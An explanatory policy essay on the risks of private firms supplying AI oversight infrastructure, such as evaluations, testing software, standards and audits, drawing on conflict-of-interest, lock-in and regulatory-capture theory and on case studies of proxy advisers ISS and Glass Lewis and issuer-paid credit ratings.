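# Risks of Private Vendors Building the Infrastructure of AI Oversight

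## What private firms supply to AI regulators, and how it can go wrong

Oversight infrastructure is the set of tests, software, standards, registers, dashboards and auditors that a regulator needs in order to know what AI systems do. Governments build some of it themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Private organisations supply much of the rest, and even the public bodies need AI developers' cooperation to see a model before its release. Buying from outside can be quick and cheap, but it can also leave a regulator with findings it should not trust, a supplier it cannot do without, or rules that someone has shaped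 to their own advantage.

### The parts

- A test puts an AI system through a task and scores the result. AISI runs tests on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before developers release them. These tests have exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.
- Software runs the tests, passing the questions to the model and recording the answers. AISI wrote a program for this called Inspect and gives it away as open source. Several other national institutes and independent testers use it.
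- A standard is a written set of criteria or methods that different people can apply in the same way. ISO/IEC 24027, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers ways to measure bias in an AI system.
- A register lists who or what has met the criteria. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has one called CertCheck, where companies can look up accredited certification bodies.
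- A dashboard gathers results in one place and keeps them current, as a web page does that ranks models by test score.
- An auditor checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The British Standards Institution, for instance, examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to see whether the system performs as intended.

An evaluator differs slightly from an auditor in that it tests what a model can do or tends to do, and there may be no pass mark. The assessed company is the one whose product or conduct is being examined. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body such as UKAS, that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model.

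### Why governments rely on private supply

British officials call this trade "AI assurance". The main source on its size is *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT counted 524 firms, with 12,572 employees and about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of a firm's output minus the goods and services it buys in. The largest group is the 225 firms that develop AI themselves. Only 84 firms specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the gross value added. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are adopters of AI that do the work in-house.

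The UK government's plan for this market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), repeats the figure of 524 firms but elsewhere attributes a count of 161 to the same 2024 analysis, without reconciling the two. The forecasts need more caution than the counts. DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 by extrapolating from the growth of the previous five years. The roadmap's figure for the same year is £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall.

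Most of the customers in these figures are companies, not regulators. Regulators often rely on suppliers indirectly, either by accepting audits that companies have bought or through laws that require companies to buy them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, interviewed assurance firms for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) and found a widespread view among them that regulators could help drive demand for their services.

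Regulators usually turn to private firms because they lack the skills in-house. Checking an AI system takes some mix of expertise in machine learning, law and standards, and few people have it. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than industry, but one institute cannot staff every regulator. Private firms are short of the same people, as they told both DSIT and the regulators, so buying from them spreads the shortage without ending it.

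Cost and speed are better reasons to use private firms. A firm that builds a set of tests can spread the cost over many customers, while a regulator that builds its own bears all of it. Official quality schemes also take time. In a survey cited by the UK government, approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. A frontier model may have a successor by then. Public funding for new methods is small compared with the market. The UK government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million, about 1% of the sector's yearly value added. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July 2026.

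A thorough audit may require access to a model's training data, its parameters and the company's records of how it manages the model, and companies hesitate to hand these over. DSIT suggests that developers' closeness to their own models may explain why they are the biggest group of suppliers. This is an awkward argument for private supply, because it favours the suppliers with the least independence. A third-party firm has only the access its client chooses to give it. One technical solution is a sealed computing environment in which an outsider can run tests without exposing confidential material. AISI has piloted one with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

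Buyers also have few ways to tell good work from bad. In 2025 the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance. It also cited the World Privacy Forum, a research group that had found faulty metrics in about 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed. Officials considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but judged the market too young for either and chose to start with professional standards for individuals. The consortium due to write these standards started work in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

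### Conflict of interest

An examiner has a conflict of interest when it has a stake that gives it a reason to reach an inaccurate finding, even if it resists doing so. The conflict can make an examiner too lenient or too harsh. An evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to find fewer weaknesses. The DRCF regulators learned that many assurance firms offer to fix the weaknesses they find, which gives those firms a reason to find more.

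The second temptation comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an honest but unfavourable report loses the client, and *V* what the client is worth. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and *R* the value of the reputation that the evaluator would then lose. Leniency pays when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *R*

Suppose a client will bring an evaluator £2 million in profit over the coming years, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the evaluator £600,000 on average. If its reputation is worth £8 million and a soft report has a 5% chance of being caught and destroying that reputation, leniency costs £400,000 on average. The evaluator is therefore £200,000 better off being lenient, even though its reputation is worth four times as much as the client.

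The break-even chance of exposure in this example is 7.5%. If the regulator repeats enough of the tests to raise the chance to 10%, the expected cost of leniency rises to £800,000, which is more than the evaluator gains from it. The regulator could instead lower *p* by stopping the client from dismissing the evaluator, who would then risk less by reporting truthfully. An issuer-pays arrangement, as in credit ratings, keeps *p* high because the assessed company chooses and pays its evaluator.

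*R* is less dependable than it looks, because reputation gives an evaluator a reason to be accurate only if its customers want accurate reports. Where a law requires a certificate, companies will buy one even if it is uninformative. Demand that exists because a law or regulator requires or rewards a private firm's product is called a regulatory licence. A firm that has one can survive considerable damage to its reputation.

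This calculation doesn't account for the honesty of many evaluators. But clients who are free to choose their evaluator can pick a lenient one, so individual honesty may not protect the market as a whole.

Fee records and contracts are enough to show a conflict of interest, but it is harder to show that the conflict changed a finding. A run of favourable reports is weak evidence, since the systems may have been good. Better evidence would come from independently re-testing the same systems, or from comparing the same examiners' findings before and after a change in who pays them.

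### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays despite worse terms or quality. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a survey of the theory by the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, explains that the costs of switching between incompatible products bind customers to their early choices and give the vendor power over them after the sale. Klemperer's *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995) describes the vendor's resulting choice between a low price that wins market share and a high price that earns more from existing customers. In an example from the Tuck School of Business's *Lock-in*, a telephone customer for whom changing carriers costs $100 will tolerate up to $99 in extra charges.

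A regulator can end up in the same position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it needs software to run its tests for another three years, and that a rival offers a program just as good as the present one for £1.2 million. Changing over would cost a further £900,000, because staff must retrain, engineers must convert old records, and somebody must re-run past tests so that new scores are comparable with old ones. The incumbent can charge anything up to £2.1 million and keep the contract:

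highest price the incumbent can charge = rival's price + regulator's cost of switching

That is 75% more than the rival's offer for the same service. If the regulator had cut the switching cost to £200,000 by insisting at the start on open formats and ownership of its data, the ceiling would be £1.4 million.

A respectable defence of such contracts is that suppliers can foresee the later profit and compete for it in advance. In the example, a supplier could bid up to £900,000 below cost for the first contract (ignoring interest), and the regulator would save at the start what it overpays later. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this competition for the market can adequately replace ordinary competition, and may be fiercer.

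Still, the discount doesn't help a regulator if a better test appears after it has committed to a supplier. A supplier with a captive customer can also let its product become outdated instead of raising the price. That may matter more in AI oversight, where a test that models have outgrown no longer separates the safe from the unsafe. Firms also have their own reasons to keep products incompatible. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that they probably do so too often, and favour public policy that promotes compatibility. Open-source tools such as Inspect help because another firm can take over the maintenance.

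The main evidence for judging whether a customer is locked in to a supplier is the renewal price compared with a rival's quote and with the price new customers pay, an itemised estimate of what leaving would cost, and complaints about quality from a customer who renews anyway. A long relationship is not evidence of lock-in, since the supplier may simply be the best. A low first price is not evidence either way, since a supplier planning to raise the price later would also start low.

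### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or enforcement away from the public interest and towards a private one. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Because the state has a power to coerce that private firms lack, an industry may want four things from it: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices.

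His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed less with the railways on long hauls. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more, because it was then competing with the trains.

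Critics of Stigler accept that business has influence. But Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, wrote in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary that Stigler overclaimed. Within about a decade of its publication, the United States had scrapped much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking and airlines, which in Stigler's theory served the incumbents. Another objection is to Stigler's method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gains by it. Every rule benefits somebody, so this method will always find a beneficiary.

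Two Harvard scholars proposed a stricter test. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture means that regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A person who alleges it should do three things:

1. state what the public interest is, in terms that others can dispute;
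2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They admit that this will miss some real cases. They have doubts even about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off America's main routes for decades and which they consider perhaps the closest to a proven case. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and the remedy is to repair the regime. Under strong capture, abolishing or entirely replacing the regime would be better than keeping it.

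Stigler and his critics had regulated industries in mind, and a firm that sells tests to a regulator is a different kind of interest. But Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a rule, and Stigler's point about entry applies well to these firms. For example, an accreditation rule that requires five years' experience of testing frontier models might be a sensible guarantee of competence, but it would also exclude nearly everyone except the firms already in the business, which may well have advised on the draft. This is a clear danger for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to check AI companies against safety standards or law, because the case for them rests partly on competition.

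Proving capture would take more than showing that a supplier profits from such a rule. Drafts, meeting records and consultation responses that trace the clause back to the supplier would help, along with a benchmark for what the rule should have been. Carpenter, writing separately in ProMarket, suggests basing the benchmark on the purpose of the statute the agency is carrying out.

### Non-profit and government evaluators

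Some suppliers do not work for profit. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* counts independent researchers from universities and civil society among the providers, alongside firms that charge a fee. But these researchers also need funding, and a grant can give them the same reason to please a funder that a fee gives a firm to please its client. Carpenter warns in the same ProMarket essay that universities increasingly depend on support from corporations and government, and that this can make them less independent judges of policy. A non-profit that depends on one large donor may have more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a company with fifty customers.

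Public evaluators have no clients, but they can still be pressured. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until it was sure that US systems were secure. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. The institute's equivalent of *V* is early access to the next model, which either the developers or a foreign government can withdraw unless Parliament passes an Act to prevent it.

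## Proxy advisers: firms that advise shareholders and sell services to the companies they judge

Most shareholders do not attend company meetings. They vote by proxy, authorising somebody else to cast their votes. A large fund may have to decide how to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Proxy advisers are firms that research these proposals and recommend how to vote. Their customers are investors, not regulators, but for years the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, let fund managers use the advice as protection against the charge of voting in their own interest. The largest proxy adviser also earns money from the companies it judges.

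### What ISS and Glass Lewis sell

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, and Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, dominate proxy advice. The US Department of Justice puts their joint share above 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) reports that ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings worldwide. Glass Lewis (2025) reported more than 1,300 clients. An investor can buy recommendations that follow the adviser's standard policy, known as the benchmark, or have the adviser apply a policy the investor has chosen. The adviser's software can then submit the votes.

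Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, bought a majority of ISS in 2021. That same year, two Canadian public pension investors sold Glass Lewis to a Canadian private equity firm and a Canadian businessman. The pension investors had owned shares in companies that Glass Lewis covered, which is a different kind of conflict of interest. In September 2026 Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data, on undisclosed terms. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the merged firm will combine investment analysis, sustainability data and voting on one platform, whereas investors now often use separate systems. A single platform may be convenient, but it would also make leaving more expensive. Both firms report that over 90% of clients renew, which could reflect either satisfaction or lock-in.

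ISS's consulting business creates the best-known conflict of interest. Through a subsidiary, ISS-Corporate, ISS advises companies on executive pay and governance. A board that wants shareholders to approve a new share plan can pay the subsidiary to help design it, and ISS's research staff will then recommend a vote for or against the plan. ISS might be lenient towards companies that pay. Even if it never is, a company may buy the consulting in case it helps, and that demand grows with ISS's influence over votes. ISS responds that it separates the two businesses and keeps its analysts from knowing who the consulting clients are.

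This conflict is milder than the one in an issuer-pays arrangement. Investors commission ISS's recommendations, so a company cannot dismiss ISS from writing them. The company can withdraw only its consulting fee, and ISS would risk losing its much larger group of investor clients if they caught it selling favourable advice.

The consulting also departs from what ISS told the government in 1987, when it asked the Justice Department whether its business model complied with antitrust law and said it would give no advice on companies' operations or business activities. The department replied that it had no intention of challenging the firm. Godoy (2026) reported in *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers* that the department withdrew that letter in August 2026 because ISS now advises companies on pay and governance. The contradiction is less clear than the department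 suggests, because ISS's 1987 examples of business activities were the purchase, production and sale of goods and services, which don't include pay plans. But ISS had described itself as an adviser to shareholders, and it later took on companies as clients too.

### How a voting rule became a reason to buy advice

In 1988 the US Department of Labor told managers of company pension plans that voting the plans' shares was part of their duty to the members. The SEC applied the principle in a 2003 rule for investment advisers, the firms that manage funds and other people's portfolios ("fund managers" here). A fund manager that votes for its clients must have policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in their best interest. The rule does not require fund managers to vote, and it does not mention buying advice on how to vote.

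Fund managers often have conflicts of interest themselves. One may run the staff pension plan of a company whose executives' pay it has to vote on, and it could lose the contract if it votes against the pay. In 2004 SEC staff told two proxy advisers, Egan-Jones and ISS, that a manager could deal with such a conflict by following the recommendations of an independent third party. The staff also accepted that a proxy adviser's income from companies did not generally destroy its independence from the fund manager, so a manager could deal with its own conflict by relying on an adviser that had a different one.

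This made the advice attractive for reasons unrelated to its quality. Subscribing cost a manager less than paying analysts to do its own research, and it gave the manager an answer for the regulator when it might otherwise have had to defend each decision. Daly (2026), the head of the SEC division responsible for fund managers, conceded in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* that the agency's past actions may have led managers to see proxy advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor". He added that the staff letters had offered something of a road map for outsourcing, and that the SEC was too slow to respond when managers extended the practice to ordinary votes where they had no conflict of interest.

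Proxy advisers thus held a regulatory licence, although a weaker one than a law requiring their product would have given them. This is harder to call regulatory capture. SEC staff write such letters in response to requests, so the two firms did seek a ruling that helped their business. But the SEC was trying to protect investors from fund managers with conflicts of interest, and Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that the firms diverted the agency from that purpose.

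SEC staff withdrew both letters in 2018. The next year the Commission itself told managers that they did not have to accept the authority to vote. It said that those that did should investigate enough to avoid basing votes on materially wrong or incomplete information, and that those that hired a proxy adviser should review how it identifies and handles its conflicts. The duopoly survived these changes. Managers had lost some legal reassurance, but subscribing still cost less than doing the research, and Daly found in 2026 that managers' policies almost universally committed them to voting every proxy.

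### How many votes ISS moves

Investors support a proposal less when ISS opposes it, but they may have disliked the proposal anyway, so this comparison cannot measure ISS's influence. To isolate that influence, Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, used a rule that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011 to "say on pay" proposals, in which shareholders cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay. ISS first compared a company's shareholder returns over one and three years with the median for its industry. If both were below the median, ISS examined the company's pay in depth, which raised the chance of a negative recommendation. A company in the 49th percentile is much like one in the 51st, so a sudden difference in votes between them should be due to ISS.

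Just above the cutoff, ISS opposed 10% of pay proposals. Just below it, ISS opposed 25%. The method divides the fall in average support at the cutoff by the rise in the share of negative recommendations:

effect of a negative recommendation = fall in average support ÷ 0.15

Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation lowers shareholder support by 25 percentage points. A drop of only about four points in average support at the cutoff is enough to imply an effect that large, because most companies on either side of it got the same recommendation.

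Their checks make it hard to attribute the difference to anything else. Votes showed no jump at the cutoff in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule. The rule did not apply to votes on directors, and those showed no jump in 2010 and 2011 either. Companies on either side of the cutoff had similar pay and other characteristics. Companies also did not bunch just above the cutoff, as they would have if they could manipulate their returns to escape review.

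ISS can influence pay without defeating a proposal. A company with 90% support would still win after losing 25 percentage points, but boards take notice of dissent above about 20%. Malenko and Shen cite a study by Ferri and Maber in which about 80% of British companies with substantial dissent removed the pay practices that had provoked it.

*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) gives an earlier and much lower estimate. It studied uncontested director elections and concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes, after controlling for company facts that investors care about anyway. The type of vote may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since Bach and Metzger, using another method, also found an effect of about 25 points in votes on directors. Malenko and Shen's design is better at separating ISS's influence from investors' own opinions,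 but it covers only pay votes in two years at companies near their industry median. They found similar correlations between recommendations and votes in later years, but these support applying the result more widely only if ISS and investors have not come to share more of the same information.

Large influence isn't necessarily bad, and Malenko and Shen don't claim that ISS's is, but they did find one hint about the quality of its advice. If ISS had objected to the same plans that careful investors found wanting through their own research, a simple correlation would overstate its effect. The simple correlation and the causal estimate are almost equal, so ISS's objections appear to have had little in common with what large, long-term shareholders had discovered for themselves, assuming that those shareholders do research and vote on it. The simpler explanation is that ISS applied general rules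 while the large investors studied the particular company, though ISS might also have known things that they didn't.

### Whether consulting income makes ISS lenient

In a 2007 report, the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, had already identified selling to both investors and companies as the industry's main conflict of interest. Li (2018), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, looked for the effect of this conflict in ISS's recommendations. His test relied on the fact that ISS served both groups, while Glass Lewis at that time sold its advice only to investors, as ProMarket explains. When Glass Lewis began covering a company that ISS already covered, ISS's clients could compare the two recommendations, which made undeserved leniency easier to notice. This raised *q*, the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation.

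After Glass Lewis began covering a company, ISS supported its management less often on most types of proposal. Glass Lewis did not choose companies at random. It might have started with those where ISS had been especially lenient, and ISS could have become stricter on them anyway. Li tested for this and for differences in the cost of covering a new company, and neither explained the result.

This is some of the better evidence that a conflict changed findings and that competition reduced the damage, but it is indirect. Fewer favourable recommendations might mean that ISS had stopped being too lenient, or that it had become too harsh to look as strict as its new rival, Glass Lewis. Competition helped here because Glass Lewis answered to investors, who want accurate advice. In credit ratings, where the assessed company picks the agency, competition had the opposite effect. The contrast between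 the two proxy advisers has also faded, since Glass Lewis now describes itself as helping companies to understand and implement good governance.

Proxy advisers that took no money from companies could still have reasons to distort their advice. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* models an adviser paid only by investors. Investors value research more when a vote is close, so the adviser can gain by recommending against the side that would otherwise win easily. Its detailed reports, which only subscribers see, can remain accurate while its headline recommendations, which often become public, are biased. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) describes a bias towards the outcomes that socially responsible investors prefer, even though they are a small part of the investor base. Both arguments rest largely on theory, while Li's concerns observed recommendations.

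### How companies design pay to pass

Companies can also adjust to proxy advisers' preferences before the advisers issue a recommendation. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) found that many of the American companies it studied had changed their pay plans before say-on-pay votes, in ways the advisers were known to favour. Share prices reacted negatively, on average, to these changes. One would expect a positive reaction if the advisers' policies had made pay better for shareholders.

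The price evidence is only suggestive, because prices may have fallen when news of a hurried change led investors to think the board expected trouble. The evidence that companies adapt is firmer. *Proxy Advisory Firms*, a review that Larcker co-wrote for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that companies make governance decisions with a favourable recommendation in mind, especially when they design share plans for employees. It also criticises the leading advisers for not disclosing how they develop their guidelines or whether they have tested the accuracy of their recommendations.

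Outsiders cannot fully check how ISS derives its policy, but companies change their pay to satisfy it, and an ISS subsidiary sells them help in doing so. All of this can happen without a biased recommendation. If the policy is wrong, part of the harm is that many boards make the same mistake at once, including boards whose own plan would have suited their company better.

### When good advice makes a vote worse

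Each investor may gain from advice that leaves investors as a whole worse off. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) explains why with a model in which each shareholder can pay for its own research, buy the adviser's recommendation or do neither, and the adviser sets its fee to earn the most profit. Shareholders who do their own research make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when their votes are added up, whereas those who follow one adviser all make the same mistake.

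A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Nine shareholders have one vote each. If each does its own research and has a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Now an adviser offers a recommendation that is right 80% of the time and costs less than research. Each shareholder is more likely to be right if it subscribes and follows the recommendation. But once five of them do so, the recommendation decides every vote, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

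The answer changes if most shareholders would not have done any research. Suppose three investigate, each again with a 70% chance of being right, and six abstain. The majority of the three is right about 78% of the time, so the same adviser now improves the result slightly. Much of the disagreement over proxy advisers depends on which of these two cases is closer to reality.

In Malenko and Malenko's full model, advice makes voting more informative only if it is accurate enough. Shareholders rely too much on poor advice and do too little research, but the adviser charges so much for very good advice that too few buy it. They also find that reducing advisers' market power can do harm, because a lower fee draws more investors away from their own research. This is compatible with Li's finding that competition made ISS less partial to management. A regulator that encourages new entrants would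 have to weigh the reduction in bias against the loss of independent judgement.

### The defence of proxy advice

Without advice, many investors would not study most proposals. A fund that owns shares in 2,000 companies, each with ten proposals a year, has 20,000 decisions to make. At an hour each, that is full-time work for about eleven people. Hiring them would seldom be worth the expense, since a decision worth $10 million to a company is worth only $10,000 to an investor with 0.1% of its shares, and that investor's vote will rarely settle the matter. One proxy adviser can do the research once for hundreds of funds. *Conflicts of Interest and Competition in the Proxy Advisory Industry* (Li, 2013) accepts that relying on the advice is an effective way for investors to reduce costs and meet their duty to clients.

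Malenko and Shen's evidence fits this. They found that ISS had more influence where shareholdings were small and dispersed, or where investors traded frequently, which is where an investor gains least from doing its own research. These investors may be the ones who would otherwise have voted blindly. But the finding also means that the investors who follow ISS most are the least able to notice when it is wrong, which limits the defence.

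Defenders also point out that clients can ignore the advice, and that a high correlation may just mean ISS listens to them. ISS argued in 2012 that its policies reflect principles many investors share. Choi and colleagues partly agree, and attribute much of ISS's influence to its gathering of facts that subscribers already consider important. Glass Lewis says most of its clients use a custom or thematic policy rather than its standard one. Sugue (2026), in *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts*, reports that the votes of more than 60 investors in data from the software firm Diligent matched the two advisers' benchmark recommendations less often in the 2025–26 season.

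These points weaken the claim that two firms control American shareholder votes. They don't refute the causal estimate, which Malenko and Shen designed to exclude agreement that would have happened anyway. A custom policy lets investors avoid a benchmark they dislike, but it doesn't protect them from inaccurate analysis. They may still depend on the adviser for facts and for the software that applies the policy.

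The last defence is that some critics have an obvious reason to want ISS weaker, including executives whose pay it opposes and companies that face proposals on climate or diversity. This is a reason to examine the remedies they propose closely, but it has no bearing on whether Li's or Malenko and Shen's results are right.

### Action against conflicts and action against unwelcome advice

Governments have acted against proxy advisers both because of their conflicts of interest and because of objections to their advice, often in the same document. A fair way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a measure would still apply if the adviser had made the opposite recommendation. A duty to disclose consulting fees would still apply, but a duty to justify advice only when it concerns climate would not.

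In 2020, the SEC classed proxy advice as a form of soliciting votes, which brings heavy filing duties, but exempted advisers that met two sets of conditions. Advisers had to disclose their conflicts of interest to clients. They also had to let companies see the advice no later than clients did, and tell clients about the companies' responses. The second set of conditions might have caught factual errors, but it also gave the assessed company a privileged place in the process. The SEC repealed that set in 2022 and kept the disclosure of conflicts.

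Courts then undid most of this regulation. In 2024, two federal appeals courts split over the repeal. The Fifth Circuit struck it down because the SEC had not properly explained its change of position, while the Sixth Circuit upheld it. A case that ISS had brought in Washington had a larger effect. A district court ruled in 2024 that an adviser who answers a client's request for advice is not soliciting votes, and the appeals court there agreed in July 2025. The conflict disclosure requirements had relied on the definition of solicitation that these courts rejected, so the SEC also lost its most direct measure against conflicts.

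In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose title refers to "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". He told four agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to examine the firms' conflicts of interest, their methods, their duties to clients, and possible coordination between investors. Those are legitimate subjects, but the title is about the owners' nationality and the content of the advice, which are irrelevant to whether ISS favours its consulting clients. The FTC had reportedly opened its own antitrust investigation of both firms a month earlier.

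The states have mostly acted against the content of the advice. Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS under antitrust or consumer protection law, alleging that it put sustainability ahead of investors' returns. No court has ruled on whether that is true. If ISS told clients that it advised purely on returns and then did something else, those clients would have a fair complaint whatever cause it was promoting. Some legislatures have passed or considered more selective laws, which require an adviser to publish a financial justification whenever a recommendation involves sustainability factors. Morrison Foerster reports that federal courts have in some cases stopped states from enforcing these laws against ISS and Glass Lewis.

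The Justice Department's withdrawal of its 1987 letter bears more directly on the conflict of interest, since its two reasons were ISS's consulting business and the concentration of the market. The department did not find that ISS had broken the law, and it stressed that following a proxy adviser's advice does not in itself raise a competition problem.

The SEC is seeking data on how ISS's clients vote. *Regulators and the Anti-DEI Witch Hunt* (Mattera, 2026), a commentary hostile to the agency, reports that it went to court in September 2026 to enforce a subpoena in an investigation of ISS's influence over investors. ISS (2026) objects that the demand is unconstitutional and would make it hand over millions of lines of data on clients' votes. It also warns of retaliation against itself and its clients. The data could show how closely investors follow ISS's advice. They would be less useful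 for finding out whether companies' payments alter that advice, because that would require matching records of consulting contracts to recommendations.

On 2 December 2026 the SEC addressed the demand for proxy advice in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2026), which says that a manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as an index fund, can agree that the manager will abstain or not vote at all. Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026) notes that the guidance also approves mirror voting, in which the fund copies the result among other shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's own investors decide. On 3 December the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain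 Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

This addresses the regulatory licence directly, because a manager with no duty to vote has no need to buy protection. But it could backfire by increasing ISS's influence if the largest index managers, which have their own research staff, stop voting. If investors with 15% of a company's shares follow ISS, and index funds with another 25% abstain, ISS's followers go from 15% to 20% of the votes cast. Mirror voting would magnify their influence in a similar way. The guidance also does nothing about the consulting conflict except repeat that managers should review a proxy adviser's policies on conflicts.

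None of these measures has made ISS choose between investors and companies as customers. Requiring that choice would be the most direct remedy for the conflict that Li studied, and it would cover advice that executives like as well as advice they dislike. Investors might have to pay more for research if consulting income now helps cover its cost.

### Glass Lewis's plan to end its standard recommendations

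Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single set of recommendations under its own house policy. It said it was doing so because American and European investors increasingly disagree and because AI has made customised advice practical. A spokesperson also cited politics, telling Reuters that "the whole geopolitical environment is attached to this", according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025).

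Glass Lewis has delayed the change from January to September 2027. Clients will then choose among four kinds of report. "Business Fundamentals" is more flexible about governance where a company has delivered strong returns, and "Foundational Governance" requires core standards. "Global Stewardship" adds financially material sustainability risks, and "Sustainability Focused" also covers risks that may become material later. In *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), Meridian Compensation Partners, which advises companies on pay, expects little effect on votes about pay and directors because the four reports may well share the same policies on both. It also predicts that index funds and public pension funds will mostly choose Foundational Governance, which would then have substantial influence, much as the benchmark has now.

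Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark* reports that ISS had no plans to scrap its own benchmark after Glass Lewis announced it would drop its benchmark policies from 2027. But ISS has begun selling research without voting recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025).

More choice may produce votes that better reflect what each investor wants, and it removes a single target for political attack. But it does little about conflicts of interest, because a firm that sells to companies can favour them in four reports as easily as in one, and outsiders may find it harder to notice. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* warns that recommendations on individual companies may move further out of public view. Malenko and Shen could measure ISS's influence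 because ISS applied one known cutoff across the market, and Li needed two sets of recommendations to compare. Researchers will have fewer such opportunities if advisers give more of their recommendations privately, under policies that differ by client.

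## Credit ratings and pollution audits: what changes when the examined company stops choosing and paying the examiner

Credit rating agencies sell mainly to the borrowers they judge, whereas proxy advisers sell mainly to the investors who read their advice. This makes rating agencies the standard example of issuer-pays. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB− or better are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". A higher rating lets the borrower pay less interest, so the borrower would rather have a flattering rating than an accurate one. Investors want accuracy, but they read the ratings for free. One obvious remedy is to have someone other than the examined company choose and pay the examiner. American lawmakers considered a version of this for credit ratings but did not go through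 with it. A pollution regulator in India tried it with environmental auditors in a randomised trial.

### How borrowers came to pay for ratings

John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909, and for decades investors paid for ratings. Moody's started charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats the observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers copy the ratings for people who had not paid. Issuers are easier to charge because they want everyone to see a good rating. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in as much as $212,500.

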